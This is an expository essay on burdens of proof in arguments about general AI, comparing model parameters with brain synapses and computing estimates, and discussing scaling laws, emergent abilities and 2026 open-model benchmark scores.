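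The claims that general AI can never be built and that it is inevitable are both false if people could build it but might not, perhaps because governments ban it. Refuting one claim therefore doesn't prove the other, and as Guerzhoy has remarked, nobody has proved general AI either intractable or inevitable.

The four main claims in the dispute carry different burdens:

| Claim | What its supporters owe | What is not enough |
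|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | A reason that applies to every program, including those nobody has written | The failures of existing programs |
| Impossible in practice | A reason to think that the missing knowledge, data or resources will always be missing | The fact that nobody knows how to do it today |
| Possible in principle | A reason to think that at least one program would do | The lack of an impossibility proof |
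| Coming soon | Evidence about particular methods, how fast they are improving and what they still can't do | An argument that general AI is possible |

People who call general AI possible in principle can offer the brain argument. An opponent then has to say which premise is false and why. Penrose, for example, rejects the premise that a computer could simulate everything the brain does, and then has to give evidence for the unknown process he has in mind. The burden of production can pass back and forth as long as each side has something new to say.

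An argument that general AI is possible does not show that it is coming soon. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was possible throughout the 350 years or so in which mathematicians failed to find one. Someone who predicts general AI within ten years also has to defend the claim that people will find out how to build it in that time.

### The devil's proof

Lawyers use the term *probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof", for a demand for proof that nobody could meet. The traditional example is proving ownership of land. A farmer who bought a field has to prove that the seller owned it, that whoever sold it to him owned it, and so on back through people who died centuries ago.

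Courts and lawmakers have found several remedies:

- *Accept an easier proof.* Someone who has openly held a field for a set number of years can become its legal owner. Walton gives the similar example of a person who disappears without explanation. If nobody hears from them for more than seven years, a court may presume that they are dead, unless evidence to the contrary turns up.
- *Reverse the burden.* The holder of a patent on a manufacturing process usually can't see how a rival makes the same product. A court can presume that the rival used the patented process unless the rival proves otherwise.
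- *Give access to the evidence.* A court can instead order the rival to hand over its records.

Proving that no machine could ever have general intelligence would be a devil's proof if it meant inspecting every possible machine. But a general argument can sometimes cover every case without anyone inspecting them one by one, as the proof that no program can solve the halting problem does. It is fair to ask for such an argument from someone who says that logic rules out general AI, because that person has claimed to have one. Unlike the farmer, who needs her proof to keep her field, that person can retreat to a weaker claim.

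It is unreasonable to demand a strict proof that something is impossible in practice. Such a proof would have to account for every future discovery, and anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. It is more sensible to accept an easier proof, such as evidence of a physical limit that new ideas are unlikely to get around.

Supporters of general AI can face a devil's proof too. In 1950, nobody could have met the demand "Build one, or admit that it's impossible", whether or not general AI was possible. But no failed project can refute the claim that some program nobody has written yet would be a general AI. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* considers a conspiracy theorist who says that the Crimean War was faked and dismisses every document as part of the fake. It makes more sense to ask him for evidence than to ask historians for a refutation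 he would accept. Likewise, supporters of general AI should give a positive reason for their view instead of waiting for someone to refute it.

A company that predicts general AI within a few years should publish the results behind the prediction, because AI companies know how their unreleased systems perform and outsiders mostly don't. Taxpayers likewise have to document their income because they have the records.

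### Belief and action

Deciding what to do is different from deciding what to believe, because mistakes in one direction can do much more harm than mistakes in the other. In an example from *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, a man who needs a longer ladder to clean some gutters could borrow one, but he doesn't know whether it is safe. Without good evidence that it is, he shouldn't climb it, but that doesn't mean he should believe it is unsafe.

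The same reasoning works with numbers. Suppose that preparing for some event costs 1 and would avert a loss of 50, and let p be the chance of the event. Without preparation the expected loss is 50p, so preparing pays if

50p > 1, or p > 2%.

In general, the threshold is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would avert. If the preparation has a 50% chance of working, the threshold doubles from 2% to 4%.

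Someone who is 97% sure that the event won't happen should therefore prepare for it while still expecting it not to happen. The threshold is not evidence about the event. If the possible loss rose to 100, the threshold would fall to 1%, but the event would be no more likely. Walton makes a similar point about a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, even though the danger of an accident doesn't make it more likely to be loaded.

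This also helps to explain the standards in court. Let g be the probability that a defendant is guilty, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is k times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then does less expected harm than acquitting if

k(1 − g) < g, or g > k/(k + 1).

If convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one are equally bad, the threshold for conviction is 50%, the same as in most civil cases. If convicting the innocent is ten times worse, the threshold is about 91%, and a juror who is 80% sure the defendant is guilty should vote to acquit. Real courts don't put a number on how much worse a wrongful conviction is, but the formula shows how "not guilty" can be the right verdict on someone who probably did it.

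Courts need a threshold because they have to reach a verdict, but two people arguing about general AI can just report how likely each thinks it is. This difference gives some support to Hahn and Oaksford's 2007 complaint about a "hasty transference" of legal burdens to everyday argument. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* replies that the two settings share a basic structure. Wigmore's example of the investor supports that reply, because the investor, like a court, has to decide.

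An official who is deciding whether to pay for preparations is in M's position, so she doesn't have to settle whether general AI is possible before she acts. But people who want her to prepare must still give her reasons. Walton (2010), in *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, found that scholars had hardly studied how burdens work when people deliberate about what to do. Since then, the usual view has been that only someone who recommends an option as the one to take has a burden of proof. *Burdens of Proposing* argues that anyone who proposes an option has one too. In the example with numbers, anyone proposing preparation would have to show that it costs about 1, that it would avert a loss of about 50, and that the chance of the event is above 2%.

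### Tiny chances of huge losses

The formula for the threshold seems to let anyone justify almost any expense by describing a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism". Suppose someone warns of an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening and would cause a loss of a trillion. The expected loss is 1,000, so under the formula it would be worth paying 999 to prevent it.

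One reply is that larger claims are usually less likely to be true. If each tenfold increase in the claimed loss makes the claim twenty times less probable, it halves the expected loss, so exaggerating the disaster weakens the case for action. Hahn and Oaksford give the example of an argument that private automatic weapons should not be banned because a ban would be the first step towards a communist state. Even people who would hate to live in such a state find this argument weak, because the chance that a ban would lead to one seems so low.

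The reply is incomplete, because nobody has shown that probabilities always fall that fast. Some people prefer to ignore every chance below a fixed limit, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate risks, each just below that limit, add up to a nearly one in a thousand chance of something terrible happening, and it would be foolish to ignore them all.

The difficulty is much smaller at a threshold of 2%, which isn't a tiny chance. Homeowners buy fire insurance against a yearly risk well below 1%, and people don't consider that fanatical. A case that depends on one chance in a billion is harder to assess, because evidence can rarely distinguish that chance from one in a trillion. Yet in the example above, using one in a trillion instead would cut the expected loss from 1,000 to 1.

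## What parameter counts say about brains

Someone who says that a trillion parameters can never match a hundred trillion synapses has at least given a reason. In February 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same kind of comparison to argue for something quite different. His example, which Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) quotes from the Observer, was a house cat. He gave it about 800 million neurons with 2,000 synapses each, so

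800 million × 2,000 = 1.6 trillion synapses,

and treated each synapse as the equivalent of a parameter. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all.

LeCun asked why such models weren't as smart as a cat if they were about the same size. He said a cat can plan complex actions and understands the physical world. He used the comparison to argue that size was not the main problem and that researchers were still missing something "conceptually big".

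How a model compares in size with a human brain depends on the estimate of the brain's synapses. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives roughly 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. The brain therefore has about 57 times as many synapses as GPT-4 reportedly had parameters on the low estimate, and about 570 times as many on the high one. A model with a hundred trillion parameters would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses on the low estimate, and a tenth as many on the high one. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, also notes that published counts of human neurons and synapses vary widely.

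It is also unclear how much of the brain to count. Readers of Language Log pointed out that much of a cat's brain handles movement, sight and hearing, whereas a language model can devote all its parameters to text.

### Why the units don't match

A parameter is a stored number that stays the same once training is over. On Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman objected to LeCun's comparison, saying that a synapse, together with the cells it connects, is much more complicated than a parameter. He thought the complexity probably matters, but said it isn't clear how much.

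Biologists use the term "synaptic strength" for several things that can change. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) lists the probability that the sending side releases its chemical signal, the number of packets of the chemical ready for release, the number of receptors on the receiving side, and how much the response grows or shrinks when signals arrive in quick succession. The same signal can therefore have a different effect a moment later.

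Synapses also form and disappear. Many sit on spines, tiny knobs on the receiving neuron. Small spines can disappear within days and large ones can last for months or years, according to *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*. The location of a new synapse can store information too. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* calculates the maximum amount from the number of possible locations. If a new synapse could connect to any of 1,000 neurons, the choice could record up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) In most artificial networks, the designers fix the connections before training, so only their strengths can change.

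All this suggests that a synapse is worth more than a parameter, but a computer can use one parameter in many places. A network that recognises photographs might apply a nine-parameter detector at each of a million positions in a picture. A synapse stays in one place, so a brain with a separate copy of that detector at every position would need nine million synapses.

Some language models also leave most of their parameters idle at any moment. A "mixture-of-experts" model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each word or piece of a word to only a few of them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time. At that proportion, a trillion-parameter model would have 88 billion active parameters. The total is better for comparing storage, because ordinary models with the same total could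 store only 1.3 times as much as these models. The active number is better for estimating how much arithmetic a model does per word.

### Fitting a network to one neuron

One way to compare the units is to ask how large an artificial network must be to do what a single neuron does. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, using a detailed computer model of a rat cortical neuron. They fed random signals to synapses all over the simulated neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input, and trained artificial networks to predict from those signals, millisecond by millisecond, whether the neuron would fire.

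They began with a much simpler textbook neuron, of the kind Feng and colleagues used in their brain-sized simulation. A network with one hidden unit could imitate it. They tried many ordinary networks on the detailed neuron without success. To get a good fit, they needed a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same filters at successive moments. It had seven layers of 128 channels each. Given one millisecond in which the neuron fired and another in which it didn't, this network scored the first higher about 99% of the time.

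The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that the network needed five to eight layers. But one hidden layer was enough after the researchers removed the neuron's NMDA receptors. These receptors pass much more current when the membrane around them is already excited, so the effects of neighbouring synapses don't simply add up.

ELSC, the brain research centre in Jerusalem where the three work, summarises the result in *In the Spotlight* as 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one real neuron. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* counts far more parameters than that, 9.2 million in the seven-layer network. If every neuron in a human brain needed that many, the total would be 9.2 × 10¹⁷, nearly a million times as many as a trillion-parameter model has.

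However, the experiment showed that a network of that size was big enough, not that it was the smallest possible. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suspected that the convolutional design was badly suited to the task. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), they built a model neuron with about twenty slowly fading memories and fitted it to the same simulated cell. One version also adds up neighbouring inputs before combining them in more complicated ways. The table shows how many parameters each design needed to predict similarly well when the cell would fire, and what that would imply for 10¹¹ neurons.

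| Design | Parameters for one neuron | Parameters for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 9.2 million | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | 5.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| The version that groups neighbouring inputs | 8,000 | 8 × 10¹⁴ |

The simulated neuron had 1,278 input channels, so the smallest design used about six parameters per input, compared with about 7,200 for the convolutional network. Most of the apparent million-fold gap came from the choice of network. Even the figure in the last row may be too high, because neurons of the same type could probably share many of their parameters.

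Recordings suggest that real neurons may be simpler still. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) found that models that give each input a separate effect and ignore combinations of inputs explain most of the variation in neurons' activity across several brain regions and species. Such a model is equivalent to a single, simple artificial neuron.

This doesn't contradict the work on the simulated cell, as Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, shows with an imaginary neuron. It has two branches with three inputs each, and it fires with probability

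P = 0.06 + 0.40(x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆),

where each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if it isn't. A branch has an effect only when all three of its inputs are active at once. If an observer can see all six inputs, a model that just adds up their separate effects captures 55% of the available information about whether the neuron will fire. If the observer sees only a summary of each branch, the figure rises to 81%, and with a single summary of the whole cell it is 99%. The neuron is just as complicated as before, but the measurements have lost the detail that would reveal it. Lynn's recordings may likewise hide complexity inside cells. Nobody yet knows how much of that complexity human abilities depend on.

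Even in artificial networks, the number of parameters doesn't determine how complex each unit should be. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) found that, with a fixed number of parameters, designers face a trade-off between the number of units and the complexity of each one.

### Storage per parameter and per synapse

The best reason to compare parameters with synapses is that both store what a system has learned. Researchers have measured how much each can store, and the results are close.

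Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The amount memorised is

H(X) − H(X | θ),

the number of bits needed to write down the data X without the model, minus the number needed with the help of the trained model θ. As the researchers added more data, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 binary digits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

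Allen-Zhu and Li instead used invented biographies containing facts such as a person's birthday and employer. Their models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two lines of work into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

For synapses, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, took advantage of a natural experiment in the hippocampus of rats, a part of the brain involved in forming memories. Sometimes one neuron makes two synapses on the same branch of another. Both have received the same signals, so if experience sets the strength of a synapse precisely, they should be equally strong. The size of a spine's head is a good indicator of strength, and in 17 such pairs the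 two heads were nearly identical, with a typical variation of 8.3%. Across all the spines, the largest head was about 60 times the size of the smallest. The number of sizes that can be told apart is then

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26,

where the factor 1.015 reflects how much overlap between neighbouring sizes the researchers allowed. Twenty-six sizes can store log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

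Samavat and colleagues analysed the same tissue by another method and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Other synapses may store less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* (Samavat, 2022) reported that the number of sizes in a different part of the hippocampus rose to 10, or about 3 bits, within half an hour of stimulation that strengthens synapses.

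At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model can store 2 to 3.6 trillion bits. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain could store 470 trillion bits with 10¹⁴ synapses, or 4,700 trillion with 10¹⁵. The brain's capacity would then be about 130 to 2,350 times the model's.

That calculation probably favors the brain, because the figure for models measures what someone can recover from a model's predictions, while the figure for synapses measures what someone can distinguish with an electron microscope. Someone inspecting a parameter with 16 binary digits would conclude that it holds up to 16 bits, but a model uses only about 3.5 of them. A brain may also be unable to use every difference a microscope can detect. Bartol and colleagues point out that a single signal can't reveal a synapse's exact strength, because synapses often fail to respond. If a synapse responds to only 10% of signals,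 averaging out the randomness to the precision they observed would take about 1,300 signals, or 22 minutes at one signal a second.

The comparison gives a rough idea of storage capacity and suggests that a trillion-parameter model stores less than a brain, but it doesn't show how much storage general intelligence needs. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters if the model went through the data 100 times. A computer can also look facts up in an ordinary database, which takes no parameters.

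### Carlsmith's estimates of computing power

A system's storage capacity is a poor guide to its speed. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) estimates how fast a computer would need to be, measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs each second. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods.

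He relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the signals between brain cells. Carlsmith thinks that each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, this means that 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each, so

10¹³ × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s at the low end, and
10¹⁵ × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the high end.

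He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons. Learning and slower chemical signals require more computation, but he doubts that they would push the total far outside this range.

The functional method estimates the brain's computing needs by scaling up from a part whose work computers can already approximate. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether size is measured by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so matching it would take 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more. Scaling up from neural networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for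 the whole brain. Carlsmith gives both figures less weight, partly because the retina is unlike the rest of the brain.

The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation in an equivalent program corresponds to at least one bit that the brain erases, the program needs no more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this kind of argument persuasive but not airtight. He only briefly discusses the communication method, which uses the rate at which information can travel around the brain.

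He concludes that, given the right software, it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as a brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. These are estimates of what would be enough, so the minimum could be lower. He compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If that bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

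Measured in operations per second, present models don't look small. A trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter needs about two trillion operations to produce each word or piece of a word. At fifty of these a second, it runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, inside Carlsmith's range and a tenth of his central figure. Yet the same model has a hundred to a thousand times fewer parameters than a brain has synapses. The two comparisons differ partly because a computer uses every parameter fifty times a second, whereas most synapses carry a signal at most once a second.

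Carlsmith warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates. He also noted that Beniaguev and colleagues' network could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, far above his range. Spieler and colleagues' later work weakens that objection without removing it. If their smallest design needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter every millisecond, then 10¹¹ copies of it would need

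8,000 × 2 × 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

This figure is several hundred times smaller than 10²¹ but still sixteen times the top of the mechanistic range. It is relevant only if the brain's abilities depend on the exact millisecond at which each neuron fires. If Lynn's simple models capture what matters, the required computation would be much lower.

Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle do any cognitive task the brain can, so his figures can't help anyone decide whether computation is enough. Someone who thinks the brain uses a process no program can reproduce would say that no number of FLOP/s is enough, and Carlsmith doesn't try to refute that view.

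The figures also don't show that general AI is close. In 2020, the Fugaku supercomputer ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the whole mechanistic range, but it was not a general AI because no one had found the software for one. Training a program also takes far more computing than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a network that needs 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

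### Learning from less text

Language models need far more text than people do, even if they are smaller than brains. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words. A person who heard or read 100,000 words every day for twenty years, equivalent to about ten hours of continuous talk a day, would take in 730 million words. The model had about 15,000 times as much text.

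People also seem to need less repetition than language models to learn a fact. A friend may remember your birthday after hearing it once or twice, while the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments had to be trained on a fact hundreds of times to store it efficiently. Language models can use a fact someone has just typed in, but that doesn't store the fact in their parameters.

Nobody knows the full explanation. People learn from sight, sound and touch as well as words, though children who are born blind also learn to speak fluently. Evolution gives people a head start, but it can't have set each synapse individually, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth at most 2 bits, and the resulting 6 billion bits are far fewer than the number of synapses. The genome must supply something more general, such as a rough plan of the brain and good rules for learning.

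The person in the example has more than 100,000 synapses for every word they have come across, while the model was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Having so many synapses may help a brain learn more from each experience. If so, the comparison of synapses and parameters would be evidence about how efficiently people learn, but it wouldn't show that a smaller system couldn't reach the same abilities by reading more.

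How much the difference matters depends on what one means by intelligence. If it means learning new skills efficiently, as Chollet proposes, then needing so much text makes a model less intelligent. If it means being able to do the tasks, the extra reading only makes training more expensive, except for skills that leave few records to learn from, like the nurse's touch.

### Too few parameters, or as many as a brain

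The argument "the model has too few parameters, so general AI is impossible" fails even if a parameter does the same work as a synapse, because it shows at most that a particular model is too small. The brain shows that 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ synapses are enough for general intelligence, but a differently designed system might need fewer. If a trillion parameters are too few, engineers can add more. A hundred trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take up 200 terabytes, which fits on about ten large hard disks. Running such a model at a useful speed would take thousands of chips, and training it would cost far more, but these are problems of money and engineering.

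The opposite argument, that a model is intelligent because it has as many parameters as a brain has synapses, is no better. A network with a hundred trillion random parameters would produce gibberish. Feng and colleagues' simulation had as many synapses as a human brain but did no intellectual task. Neuron counts are a poor guide to intelligence even among animals, since an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. LeCun's own example also shows how little a matching count implies, because GPT-4 could summarise a news article but couldn't control a body that jumps onto a fence, as a cat can.

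## What model size says about ability

Language models are easier to compare with one another than with brains, because parameters have much the same function in all of them. For several years each new model was bigger and better than the last, so people got used to judging a model's ability by its parameter count, a method that was never very reliable and is less reliable now.

### The formula for prediction error

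A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if p was 10%, the loss is 2.30. The average loss over a large amount of text, L, measures how badly the model predicts.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts L from the size of a model and the amount of its training. The best-known one is

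L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers find the other values by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses. The term A/N^α is the error that comes from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the error that comes from having too little text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. It isn't zero, because most sentences could continue in several ways and nobody can be sure which one the writer chose.

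In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and text. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so doubling the parameters on the same budget means halving the text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens per parameter.

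By that rule, Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model at the time, was far too big for its training. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly one token per parameter. Hoffmann's group used the same amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

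The formula shows why. With the constants that Hoffmann's group fitted (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the predicted losses are

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. Unlimited parameters would have reduced its error by only 0.052. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, but too little text still contributed more to Gopher's error than too few parameters.

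The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but companies often have other goals. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects to answer billions of questions may train one on far more text than the rule recommends. The 8-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost a hundred times the recommended amount. Parameter count alone is an even poorer guide to the ability of such models.

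### Which tasks a lower loss brings

The small drop from 1.99 to 1.94 means that the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token rises from about 13.6% to 14.4%. Nobody could have predicted from those two percentages that Chinchilla would gain seven points on an exam.

Loss is an average over the tokens in a large body of text, and many of them have little to do with any particular task. In a worked solution to a maths problem, most of the words are easy to predict, and one wrong digit ruins the answer while barely changing the average. Two models can also have the same loss even if one is better at chemistry and the other at dialogue.

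In 2022, some abilities seemed to appear without warning as models grew. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian as examples. On these tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly.

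Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were a "mirage" produced by the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability q, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability q¹⁰:

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
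| 90% | 35% |
| 98% | 82% |

In their main experiment, Schaeffer and his co-authors gave arithmetic problems to GPT-3 models of different sizes. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when they counted only whole answers, but it grew smoothly when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Larger models were steadily better at getting individual digits right, but almost no whole answers were correct until the models reached a certain size. With many more test questions, the researchers could also see that the small models did slightly better than chance. They then produced similar "emergence" in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

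A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that the jumps have not disappeared. It cites tasks such as translation between French and English and a form of arithmetic with remainders, where the smoother scores still show breaks. A practical objection is that someone adding up an invoice cannot use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct, so a jump in fully correct answers matters to them even if it has an ordinary explanation.

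Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argue that the smooth scores can mislead too. One such score is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to put 25% on every option instead, its score halves to 0.75, even though it has learned nothing about any question.

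Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and found that some abilities appear only once a model's loss falls below a certain value, even with continuous scores. They propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. By that definition, a smaller model trained on enough text to reach the same loss should also have the ability.

Research from 2026 suggests that both camps were partly right. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier words to use. By altering a small set of these heads in trained models, the researchers could bring out abilities before they would have arisen naturally. They report that abilities arise abruptly and at random points while the loss falls smoothly. To explain this, they cite an earlier hypothesis that a model learns many separate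 skills, each suddenly. If a model learned ten thousand skills at different times, and each lowered the loss slightly, the loss curve would look smooth, but a test of any single skill would show a jump.

If that account is correct, even a perfect formula for the loss would not give the size at which a model learns to multiply.

### Sizes and scores of open models

Most leading American companies keep the sizes of their models secret, but developers of open-weight models publish the parameters for anyone to download. The table lists eleven such models by size, taken from *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* as of autumn 2026, a page by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The score is the company's Progress Index v1, which combines results from many tests using a statistical method also used in educational testing. All eleven are mixture-of-experts models, so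 they use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to produce each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Progress Index v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 341 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 318 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1 trillion | 42 billion | 321 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 327 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 323 |
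| Step 5 Preview | 600 billion | 27 billion | 318 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 322 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 324 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 428 billion | 23 billion | 318 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 319 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | 6 billion | 320 |

The largest model scores highest by a clear margin. The other ten score within nine points of one another, although the largest of them has thirteen times as many parameters as the smallest. Of Alibaba's two Qwen models, the one with 180 billion parameters scores slightly higher than the one with 2.4 trillion.

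This is not a fair sample of all models. It includes only the highest scorers, all with more than 150 billion parameters, so it leaves out small models and any large ones that did badly. Size would probably matter more across a wider range, though some small models also do very well. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' other measure, the Intelligence Index. That was one point below a DeepSeek model with about sixty times as many parameters.

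A total score can also hide large differences between tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)* compares GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3, an earlier model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 did better on very hard exam questions, by 26.9% to 17.9%, and on research-level physics. GLM-5.3, with about a quarter of the parameters, did far better on tasks done by typing commands into a computer, by 41.9% to 12.6%. This would fit the idea that parameters matter most for storing knowledge, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish it.

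Scores from different versions of an index shouldn't be compared directly. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index in August 2026, 45 on version 4.3.2 in Artificial Analysis' comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 32 on version 5.0.1. The scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones. On version 4.3.2, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 39. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)* lists a score of 44 from the same period for the much larger Kimi K3, one point below GLM-5.3.

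### What else changes a model's ability

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) lists these scores beside descriptions of how each model works. He warns that a difference in score can't show which design choice caused it, since the cause could also be training data, post-training, tools, reasoning settings or the amount of computing used for each answer.

Post-training is everything engineers do to a model after it has first learned to predict text. They may train it on examples of good answers, or let it attempt problems and reinforce whatever led to correct solutions. GLM-5.3 is close to a clean test of how much this adds, because it uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In mid-August 2026, the older model scored 53 on the Intelligence Index and the newer one scored 60. If both figures come from the same version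 of the index, which seems likely because they are a day apart, further training raised the score by seven points without adding parameters.

Many models can also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user can choose how long. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 324 on the Progress Index at its highest setting and 319 at the next one down. That five-point difference is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the ten closely matched models in the table. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists Mistral Large 4 at 26 on the Intelligence Index at its high setting and 23 at medium, with the same parameters at both settings.

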